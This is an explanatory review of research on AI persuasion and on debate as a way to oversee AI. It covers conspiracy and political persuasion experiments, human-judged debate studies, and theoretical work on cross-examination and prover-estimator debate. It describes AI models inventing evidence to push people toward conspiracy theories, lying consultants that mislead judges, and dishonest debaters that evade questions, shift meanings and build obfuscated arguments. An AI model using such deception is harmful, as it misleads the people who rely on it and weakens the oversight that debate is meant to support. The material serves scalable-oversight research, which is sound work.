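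*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI model could argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Each of the 3,996 American participants chose a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The model then argued either for or against the theory. In all but one of the experiments, it was allowed to invent evidence. Automated fact-checking classed about 91% of the theories as false.

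| Model | Average change when arguing for the theory | Average change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were free to lie, neither arguing for the theories nor arguing against them was consistently more persuasive. The last three models, among the most advanced at the time, shifted belief by an average of 20 points in each direction. A fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them instead, so people who talked to it believed the theory 14 points less afterward. A debater trained to win would not refuse. GPT-5.2's result reflects how its developer trained it and is weak evidence of how well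 people resist falsehood.

Truth had one advantage that the averages do not show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The scale may explain part of this difference, because the average participant began at 55, where a 40-point fall ends at 15 but a 40-point rise ends at 95, close to certainty. Still, later experiments in the series found the same pattern, and an overseer may care more about a few people changing their minds completely than about many people moving slightly.

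The two kinds of persuasion could also differ in how long they last, but these experiments can't test that because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, for ethical reasons, corrected the false claims before participants left. No two-month results therefore exist for people whom an AI talked into a conspiracy theory, as they do for people whom it talked out of one. The experiments also don't show whether an AI could persuade people who firmly reject a theory, because all the participants began unsure.

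### Many claims, not all of them true

The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that the amount of apparent evidence a persuader offers matters more than its freedom to lie, even though a persuader that can lie has more arguments to choose from. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Most of the issues were matters of opinion, so the study can't compare true conclusions with false ones, but it does show how accuracy changes when a model becomes more persuasive.

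The models were most persuasive when they presented a lot of facts, or statements that looked like facts. Telling a model to concentrate on information made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. But models that gave more information were often less accurate. Telling a recent version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

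Training had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion, then had the persuader generate at least 12 replies and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This resembles training a debater on the judge's verdicts, except that there is no opponent. For the open-source models, the method increased the effect on opinions by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The drop in accuracy is small, but it occurred even though the procedure rewarded only persuasiveness, not lying.

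Falsehood itself may not have persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The gap between models was much larger in the later conspiracy experiment. When arguing for a theory, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 41% of the time, yet Claude moved people at least as far. With so few models, other differences between them could explain this, but neither study suggests that more lying is more persuasive.

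A persuader can still mislead people with true claims, for instance by mentioning a suspicious coincidence and leaving out the ordinary explanation. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, the share of false claims it made for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief fell by more than half. Some of that drop came from the 15% of conversations in which it did not argue for the theory. In the rest, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction.

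The listener is then like the arbitrator who hears only the client in the roof dispute. Checking quotations or facts one at a time can't solve this problem, because the argument misleads by leaving something out. An opponent who knows the ordinary explanation has a strong reason to supply it.

An opponent would also have plenty of false claims to attack. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods they studied would produce about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven errors, compared with about one in an average conversation. Exposing one is enough to win if the judge votes against any debater caught lying. Otherwise the honest side has to use its limited words to correct one error after another.

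The effects on political opinions also faded more than those on conspiracy beliefs. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original change. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a machine in ordinary life. The participants could leave after two exchanges and stayed for an average of seven, but they had signed up for a paid study. This concern doesn't apply to a debate judge, who has to keep listening.

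### Readers who ask for counterarguments

People sometimes seek out arguments against their own opinions. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning and invite others to challenge it. According to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), the poster marks a successful challenge with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how and why it changed their view. This gives researchers the poster's own record of which arguments worked.

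*Winning Arguments* (Tan et al., 2016) used discussions from the forum's early years to study what successful challenges have in common. It found that success was related both to how the two sides interacted and to what the challengers wrote. The wording of a reply, and how it compared with the wording of the original post, helped predict whether the reply would earn a delta.

The forum's weakness as evidence about truth is that a delta records a change of mind, whether or not the new view is more accurate. Many discussions are about subjects with no known answer, such as abortion and gun control. If wording predicts success, it may be because style persuades people, or because people with better arguments word them differently. A researcher could learn more by selecting posts about checkable facts and comparing how often true and false challenges earn a delta.

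The posters are also unusually receptive, since they have said in public that they may be wrong. An average discussion attracts 54 replies from people who are there to challenge the poster, so the poster is both the judge and the only person defending the original view. If even these posters often awarded deltas to false claims, that would be a bad sign for debate. If they rarely did, that would not show that less open-minded judges would do as well.

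### What people pass on

Falsehood does seem to spread much further than truth. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied about 126,000 rumours that some 3 million people spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The top 1% of false rumours reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, whereas true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. False rumours also spread faster, particularly those about politics. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest their novelty as a possible reason.

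Their paper also reported that false rumours spread in a different pattern, for example through longer chains of people. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data and found that this difference came almost entirely from false rumours reaching more people. True and false rumours that had reached similar numbers of people spread in much the same pattern. The reanalysis doesn't dispute that false rumours reached more people, but it suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people are somewhat more likely to pass on a false rumour when they see it.

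A small difference in people's willingness to share a rumour can make a large difference to how far it spreads. If each share leads to 0.8 further shares on average, the rumour will collect about 5 shares in total, and at 0.9 it will collect about 10. A large gap in reach is therefore poor evidence of a large gap in persuasiveness.

Passing on a rumour is also different from believing it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured both in their last experiment. They asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after talking to the AI, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Conversations against the theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Conversations for the theory had much less effect, even with Claude and Grok, which had changed people's private beliefs about equally in both directions. With those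 models, the share rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance.

People may be more careful about what they say in public because they don't want others to catch them spreading something false. This can be true despite the Twitter data, because most people may hesitate to share a doubtful story while a small number of keen users share many of them. The participants were also writing imaginary posts for researchers, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

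### What a reply adds

In these experiments, truth had an average advantage close to zero when the speaker had no opponent and the listener was unsure of the answer. In a debate, the advantage therefore has to come mostly from the reply. Public arguments about science give some idea of what happens without a reply. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six experiments on how to limit the influence of a speaker who denies established science, such as the safety of vaccines. When nobody responded to the denier, audiences became less favourable to vaccination and similar behaviour, and less inclined to do it.

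Schmid and Betsch tested topic rebuttals, which give the facts, and technique rebuttals, which explain the trick. If a denier says nobody should take a vaccine until scientists prove it completely safe, a topic rebuttal describes the vaccine's safety record, while a technique rebuttal points out that no medicine could meet that standard. Both reduced the denier's influence, and using them together worked no better than using one. The experiments gave no sign that rebuttals backfire. According to Scientific American, the rebuttals helped most with people already inclined to doubt the science.

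Technique rebuttals partly answer the worry that falsehoods take longer to refute than to state. Science deniers use the same few tricks on many subjects, so a judge who has learned to recognise one needs only a brief reminder. However, a dishonest debater can also accuse its opponent of using a trick, and a judge who can't follow the subject may not know which accusation is fair.

The conspiracy experiments better show how much a rebuttal can change belief. After an AI argued for a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it might have used false claims, then talked to a second AI that had read the conversation and rebutted those claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to 6 points below its level before the first conversation.

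The correction did not fully make up for the lie having come first. People who heard only the case against the theory ended 12 points below where they started, twice as far as those who heard the false case and then the correction. With the standard version of GPT-4o, the first group ended 13 points below and the second 3. The comparison is rough because the correction addressed particular false claims, not the whole theory, but an early falsehood may keep some of its effect even after a good rebuttal.

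In their last experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also gave the corrective conversation to participants who had heard the case against their own theory. The conversation reversed the effect of the false arguments but left the effect of the true ones in place. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a reply can help truth in particular, rather than just pull people back towards their earlier views.

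The conditions were very favourable to the reply, though. The experimenters had told people who heard the false case that they had probably been misled, and the second AI, which was trying to be accurate, had the last word. In a debate, the judge gets no such warning and hears each side accuse the other of lying. The dishonest side can also defend its claims and attack the true ones. To find out how much of the benefit remains in a debate, experimenters need to let the liar respond, as in Rahman and colleagues' debates on COVID-19 claims before human judges.

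## Debates with known answers, judged by people

Since 2022, six experiments have put opposing arguments before human judges on questions whose answers the experimenters knew. In two, judges who read the arguments did no better than judges who saw only the supporting extracts. Debate helped in the other four, at least under some conditions, but the judges' final accuracy ranged from 58% to 88%. Much of that variation seems to depend on whether the judge could check anything the debaters wrote.

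### Arguments beside an open story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took the questions for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* from QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They hired 14 experienced writers, who read each story and argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three short extracts. When a judge chose their answer, writers earned a bonus of 50 cents if it was false or 10 cents if it was true, because false answers are harder to defend.

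The 194 judges could see the whole story for 90 seconds, which was too short to read it. With the story alone, they chose correctly 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the experimenters had picked the false answer. Accuracy was 72% to 74% when they also saw the extracts, and 68% to 72% when they saw both extracts and arguments. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them because they seemed misleading.

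In that experiment, neither writer could answer the other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They used 16 judges, the more accurate half of a trial group, and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges who read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and extracts. The difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers rated the honest side's counter-arguments at 7.9 out of 10 and the dishonest side's at 7.1, so poor work by the honest side doesn't explain the result.

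These results are weaker evidence against debate than they seem. The main comparison was with judges who saw extracts chosen by the two sides but no arguments, so it tested whether arguments add anything to the extracts. In the one-turn experiment, judges with both extracts and arguments did slightly better than judges with the story alone. The judges could also search the story themselves, whereas the supervisor of a more capable AI system would depend much more on the debaters. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were arguable even for people who had read it.

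### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues used the same collection of questions but hid the story from the judge. In this hidden-text design, the debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only what they wrote and quoted. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. Software highlighted any passage that matched the story word for word, so the judge could verify the quotations.

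A question from Parrish and colleagues' experiments shows the uses and limits of verified quotation. It asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has carried off some humans. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the false answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The dishonest side can quote a real line in which the ship's machine mentions its masters, then add that bounty hunters usually want their captives unharmed. The honest side can quote another line, in which the masters only wish to question and examine the humans. But no quotation can prove that bounty hunters appear nowhere in the story, so the judge has to notice that the dishonest side never quoted a line that mentions them.

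The 19 participants in Michael and colleagues' study served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were on New York University's debate team and six were researchers on the project. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but they lost a few points in a ranking for each extra round.

| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 |
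| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 |

With human debaters, debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. That calculation treats every session as independent, although the same people took part in many sessions and several questions came from the same story. Michael and colleagues also began the consultancies months after the debates. They report checks that support the result, but the advantage is less certain than the calculation suggests.

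The judges' score of 84% is impressive in itself. They had seen on average only 3.5% of the story's text, and Michael and colleagues estimate that people who had read the story would score about 92.5%.

GPT-4 was poor at both debating and deceiving judges. About 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. When it defended the false answer as a consultant, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. The lack of an advantage for AI debate is therefore weak evidence about debates between skilled systems.

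In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had missed useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anybody could reply. More practice should help with the first problem, but it would help liars too. Michael and colleagues point out that a liar's missed opportunities are hard to count, because somebody has to invent the better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

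### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues kept the hidden text and verified quotations but had AI models do all the debating. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words in total. To make the arguments more persuasive, the experimenters had each copy write 16 versions of every argument, and another AI model picked the one most likely to convince a judge.

The 21 human judges, who had passed a training phase, made 953 judgments on 47 questions, divided between debate and consultancy. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. In a separate test on other questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

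Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when both sides improve. They ran a tournament between 20 versions of several AI models, with an AI judge, and compared how well each version did with true and false answers. Every model did better with the true answer, and the more persuasive versions had a larger advantage when defending it, so the judge's accuracy rose. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because they improved more at defending false answers than true ones.

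This is the pattern that supporters of debate hope for, but the test covers a narrow range. The models' developers had trained them to be honest, and choosing the best of 16 drafts pushes them to win much less strongly than training on debate verdicts would. The check with human judges was also limited. As expected, they were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though the AI judges had rated one far above the other, so people and AI models evidently differ in what persuades them.

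### Why verified quotation may favour the honest side

Khan and colleagues measured how much the quotations mattered by removing parts of the debate. Their AI judge was most accurate when debaters could present only quotations, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Without quotations, the dishonest side could lie more freely. Human judges did not take this test, but 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

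Parrish and colleagues' judges also did best when they saw extracts without arguments. Both findings fit Milgrom and Roberts's model of disclosure, since a debater may help the judge mainly by showing evidence that its opponent left out. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, judges had to ask questions to get such evidence, and their failure to get it contributed to 74% of the wrong verdicts.

The choice of questions also helped the honest side. Michael et al. and Khan et al. kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the story clearly supports the true answer, even if a hurried reader would miss it. This selection makes the known answers reliable, but it removes the questions on which careful readers disagree, where a false answer would be easiest to defend. The experimenters did help the dishonest side in one way, by assigning it the wrong answer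 that readers had found most tempting.

Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on evidence the judge can trust, such as documents, data or experiments. This could work well for a dispute about a contract, but it would work less well when an AI system's answer depends on knowledge absorbed from millions of documents, which it can't easily cite.

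### Claims about COVID-19

In the hidden-text experiments, judges had no reason to care which answer was right. Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people have strong opinions, using 121 claims about COVID-19 from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources the experimenters had supplied, and the judge could ask questions after each round. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptical of them.

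| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

There were 448 sessions of each kind. Debate produced about the same gain in both groups, and its final advantage over consultancy was clear only among mainstream judges. Each judge completed several sessions, so the experiment provides less independent information than 448 sessions with different judges would.

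Rahman and colleagues report results for truthful and lying consultants separately. Comparing these with the debate results shows that facing an opponent made both sides less persuasive but reduced the liar's persuasiveness more, as debate requires. A lying consultant talked judges out of a correct answer in 51% of the sessions where they began with one. In debates, judges who began with the correct answer abandoned it 12% to 20% of the time, depending on how confident they had been. A truthful consultant corrected 75% of mistaken judges, while debate corrected 33% to 62%.

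The judges' confidence was still a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Debate judges did only slightly better than that, at 0.231, and consultancy judges did worse, at 0.335.

The judges held strong opinions about COVID-19, but the two groups were almost equally accurate at the start. Their general views evidently did little to help them judge whether a specific claim was true, so this was a weaker test of prior belief than it may appear.

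### The 2026 experiment: 38 right answers become 53

Carro and colleagues tied the general belief to the specific question. They wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technological subjects. For example, a participant first said whether people have ever built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, then chose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s. The true account was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false account was that the United States paid for research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

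Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three turns of up to 100 words each. In the debate on this question, the honest side pointed to Concorde, which began passenger service in 1976. The dishonest side answered that nobody can ban an aircraft that doesn't functionally exist. Each participant judged one debate and could not look anything up. No software checked what the debaters wrote.

Accuracy among the 92 judges in the main debate condition rose from 41.3% (38 correct) before the debate to 57.6% (53 correct) after it. This gain of 15 matches the reported changes of mind, with 19 judges moving to the right answer and 4 moving away from it. Among the 80 judges in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% (41 correct) to 48.8% (39 correct).

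The rise of 15 correct answers is statistically significant, even after Carro and colleagues adjust for the number of tests they ran. But a supervisor also needs to know whether the final verdicts are better than guesses. Of the 92 final verdicts, 53 were correct, and coin tosses would give a result at least that far from half about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so this group alone does not show that judges did better than chance after a debate.

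Debate's final accuracy is also not clearly better than consultancy's. The gap is 9 percentage points, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. Comparing the changes in accuracy makes debate's advantage look larger than it is. The debate group gained 16 points and the consultancy group lost 2 or 3, but more than half of that 19-point difference was there at the start, when the debate group was 10 points behind. Neither group had read anything yet, so debate can't have caused that starting gap.

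The judges' changes of mind are better evidence that the arguments helped. Of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer, 35% corrected it, while only 11% of the 38 who began with the right answer gave it up. If judges had just guessed again, the two rates should have been similar, as they were in consultancy (41% and 44%).

Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels add another 232 people, who read a debate and answered alone before any discussion. Across all 324 judges, the number of correct answers rose from 157 (48%) to 190 (59%). Coin tosses would give a result at least that far from half only about twice in a thousand times. Debate therefore probably helped these judges, though about four verdicts in ten were still wrong. Debate's advantage over consultancy could still be due to chance, mainly because only 80 people took part in consultancy.

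Among the 324 judges, debate raised accuracy from 65% to 70% for those with the correct general belief and from 28% to 44% for those with a false one. The second group improved more but was still less accurate than random guessing.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. They got 58.4% right, almost the same as people who answered the debated question, although this too could be due to chance. The scores may be similar because Carro and colleagues set an unusual rule. Each debater had to argue consistently from a general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and a judge who accepted that belief could use it to answer several related questions.

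### Panels and confidence

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and used each group's majority answer. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more confident judges more weight raised the figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

These are the largest gains in the study, but voting exaggerates them. When individuals are right slightly less than half the time, a majority of them is right even less often, so voting lowers the starting figure as well as raising the final one. A simple majority improved final accuracy by only about four points over the 59% for individuals. Voting also can't remove systematic judge error. After the debate, groups in which most members held the correct general belief were right 83% of the time, compared with 42% for groups in which most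 held the false one.

Discussion did not make judges more accurate. In one condition, 127 people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Discussion had worked very well on the Paul and Linda problem, where one person could prove the answer to the others, but these judges had no proof to share. When a human judge talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose slightly, from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

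Confidence was more useful as a filter. Judges in the main debate and human discussion conditions were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident, but only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. Khan and colleagues' judges were much more reliable. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of the debates, and 94% of those verdicts were right. A supervisor who hears only one adviser has more reason to distrust their own confidence. Carro and colleagues' consultancy judges were more confident than the debate judges (73 against 68) but were right less often.

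### AI models in the judge's place

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with AI judges and got mixed results. These models could often already answer the questions correctly. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. For some small models, the order of the arguments mattered more than their content. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second.

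The experimenters also told some models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then answered 13% of the questions correctly before the debate and 8% after it. Panels of three copies of the same model fell from 49.0% to 44.0% accuracy when they had to reach a consensus. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models, with different invented backgrounds, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion.

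Rahman and colleagues had a more favourable result for AI judges. When given the personal characteristics and beliefs of human participants, the AI judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for people. Neither study supports using AI judges to predict how well human judges will do, because the models started with different knowledge from people and made different mistakes.

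### Which conditions produced gains

The table shows the results for human judges. In Parrish and colleagues' experiments, the comparison is with judges who saw the story and extracts but no arguments.

| Experiment | Debaters | What the judge saw besides arguments | Sample | Comparison | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Paid writers | Story for 90 seconds, extracts | 194 judges | 72–74% | 68–72% |
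| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Paid writers | Story for 5 minutes, extracts | 16 judges | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly skilled debaters | Verified quotations | 154 debates | Consultancy 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | 87 debates | Consultancy 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations | 21 judges | No help 60%, consultancy 78% | 88% |
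| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Citations | 448 debates | Before debate 63.2%, consultancy 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 92 judges | Before debate 41.3%, consultancy 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate did not help when the comparison group already had the evidence from both sides, or when the debaters used their evidence badly. It helped most when the judge could not see the source and skilled debaters could quote from it. Debate still helped Carro and colleagues' judges somewhat even though they had no evidence to check, so verified evidence isn't strictly necessary. However, their final accuracy was by far the lowest.

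Debaters' replies to each other may matter less than the proposal for AI debate suggests. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with two consultancies, one for each answer, using AI judges. On easy questions, the judges' accuracy was 73.5% with one consultancy, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions, it was 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of the benefit came from hearing a case for each answer, though debate added almost four points on hard questions. Judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, which may explain why a second turn helped so little in Parrish and colleagues' study.

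The difference between Khan and colleagues' 88% and Carro and colleagues' 58% can't all be due to quotation. Khan and colleagues selected and trained their judges, who judged many debates over several weeks, while Carro and colleagues' participants saw one debate each. The questions and the judges' prior beliefs also differed. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to give human judges the same questions with and without verified quotation, which none of the six experiments did.

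## How the dishonest side wins

Even in the experiments where debate helped, judges made many mistakes. The honest side would prevent some of them by using the evidence better. But some dishonest tactics can work even against an opponent who knows the right answer, and judges also make mistakes that neither debater causes.

### Evasion and shifting meanings

Researchers at OpenAI encountered several of these tactics in 2019, when they ran debates between people on short physics problems. One problem was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same.) Barnes, Christiano and colleagues write in *Writeup* (2020) that they wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Their early debates, in which people simply exchanged text, did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges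 spent about an hour on them.

The honest side often couldn't get its opponent to answer questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the result would change if some parts of the ice were denser than others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a new one. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

Barnes and colleagues therefore gave the debates more structure. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's. The next round dealt with only one of the disputed claims, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. This made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but they could still change what they meant by their words.

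One debate was about an iceberg that contained a large bubble of air. The dishonest side said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. This argument works only if "the iceberg" changes its meaning halfway through. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't spill over, because the air was also pushing water aside before it escaped. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase.

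The dishonest side could defend whichever step the honest side attacked by choosing the meaning that made that step true. The honest side could try to explain this, but it had only 250 characters for its argument and a judge who found the subject confusing. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining the trick did not reliably work.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Their remedy was a form of cross-examination that is impossible with human witnesses. Software can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent has since attacked, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. The opponent can then quote the copy's answer to the judge.

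For example, a dishonest debater might say that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It claims that three are up to 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest one whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, 5 has been counted twice. If it doesn't, the range contains only one prime, 7. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

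In the theoretical model, cross-examination extends what perfect play can settle from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each debater knows what the other knows, so the honest side can predict the answers and attack the right step.
- The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, and votes against a debater caught lying or misleading.
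- The dishonest side eventually has to say something specific. Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

They also worried that the game might have no equilibrium, because a debater does better if its opponent can't predict it but its own copies still agree with it.

Human debaters can't be copied partway through a debate and questioned later, so they used a substitute. An opponent surprised by an answer could return the debate to the point where the disputed term first appeared and choose a different line of attack. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. Barnes and colleagues also designed a version in which the question goes to a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, but they had not tested it. They describe cross-examination as promising in several practical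 examples but give no win rates, so the evidence from human debates is limited.

### An error that nobody can find

Cross-examination can clarify what an argument means, but the honest side still has to know which step is wrong. Barnes had this problem when playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. Barnes was confident that, without friction, both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

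The honest side could still have presented the perpetual motion argument, but the judge would then have had to weigh one whole argument against another, which debate is supposed to avoid.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that obfuscated arguments like this one were a general problem. Even when both debaters know the conclusion is false, neither may know which of the many steps is wrong.

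An honest debater can know as much as the opponent and still be unable to say where a false argument goes wrong. Suppose a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because no prime below a certain size divides it and no prime above that size does either. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, they would need to know roughly how large the factors are, and there is no known fast method for finding them.

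If the dishonest side keeps dividing the range in two, 20 rounds produce about a million smaller claims, of which at most two are false. An honest side that has to guess will almost always dispute a true one.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this argument would fool a judge, because the honest side could explain that factors are hard to find even when they exist. They were more worried about the physics problems, because for every one they studied, they could build a false argument that they saw no way to tell from an honest one.

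The dishonest side doesn't need to know where the error is, either. It chooses a claim that would support its answer and is about as likely to be true as false. It then argues that the claim is true and that its answer follows from it. If the answer is false, at least one of these two steps must be wrong. The dishonest side then supports each step with two more in the same way. In an idealised version, ten rounds produce 1,024 steps, only one of which is wrong.

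The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the honest argument for each of two physics problems, and each partial argument already had about 30 steps. If the judge accepts a long argument until somebody finds an error in it, the dishonest side can win with an obfuscated argument. But if the judge rejects it whenever the opponent says there must be an error somewhere, the dishonest side can defeat a sound argument that way.

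Honest debaters might avoid some of these defeats by giving several independent reasons for an answer, so that an error in one doesn't ruin the rest. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors. In free exchanges of text, they found it less clear that obfuscation helped the dishonest side, which had easier tactics. Their debates are good evidence that people can construct obfuscated arguments, but they don't show how often those arguments would win.

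### Estimating the chance of an error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One debater, the prover, answers the question and divides the argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. The prover gains if it is right about the direction, and gains more the further off the estimate was. A person judges only the final claim.

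Suppose an argument has ten steps and one is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator gives each step a 90% chance of being true, and adds that they aren't all true. The prover can pick a step and say that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the step is true and the prover gains 0.1, but one time in ten the step is false and it loses 0.9. On average it gains nothing, so the prover no longer benefits from obfuscation.

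Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator always exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. However, their construction requires the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

A dishonest estimator can reject the conclusion of an argument whose ten steps are all true by giving each step a 90% chance of being true. The honest prover knows that each estimate is too low, but only by 10 points, which is small compared with the error about the conclusion. With 100 steps, an error of one point in each could be enough. Honest provers therefore need stable arguments, in which small errors about the steps can't make much difference to the conclusion.

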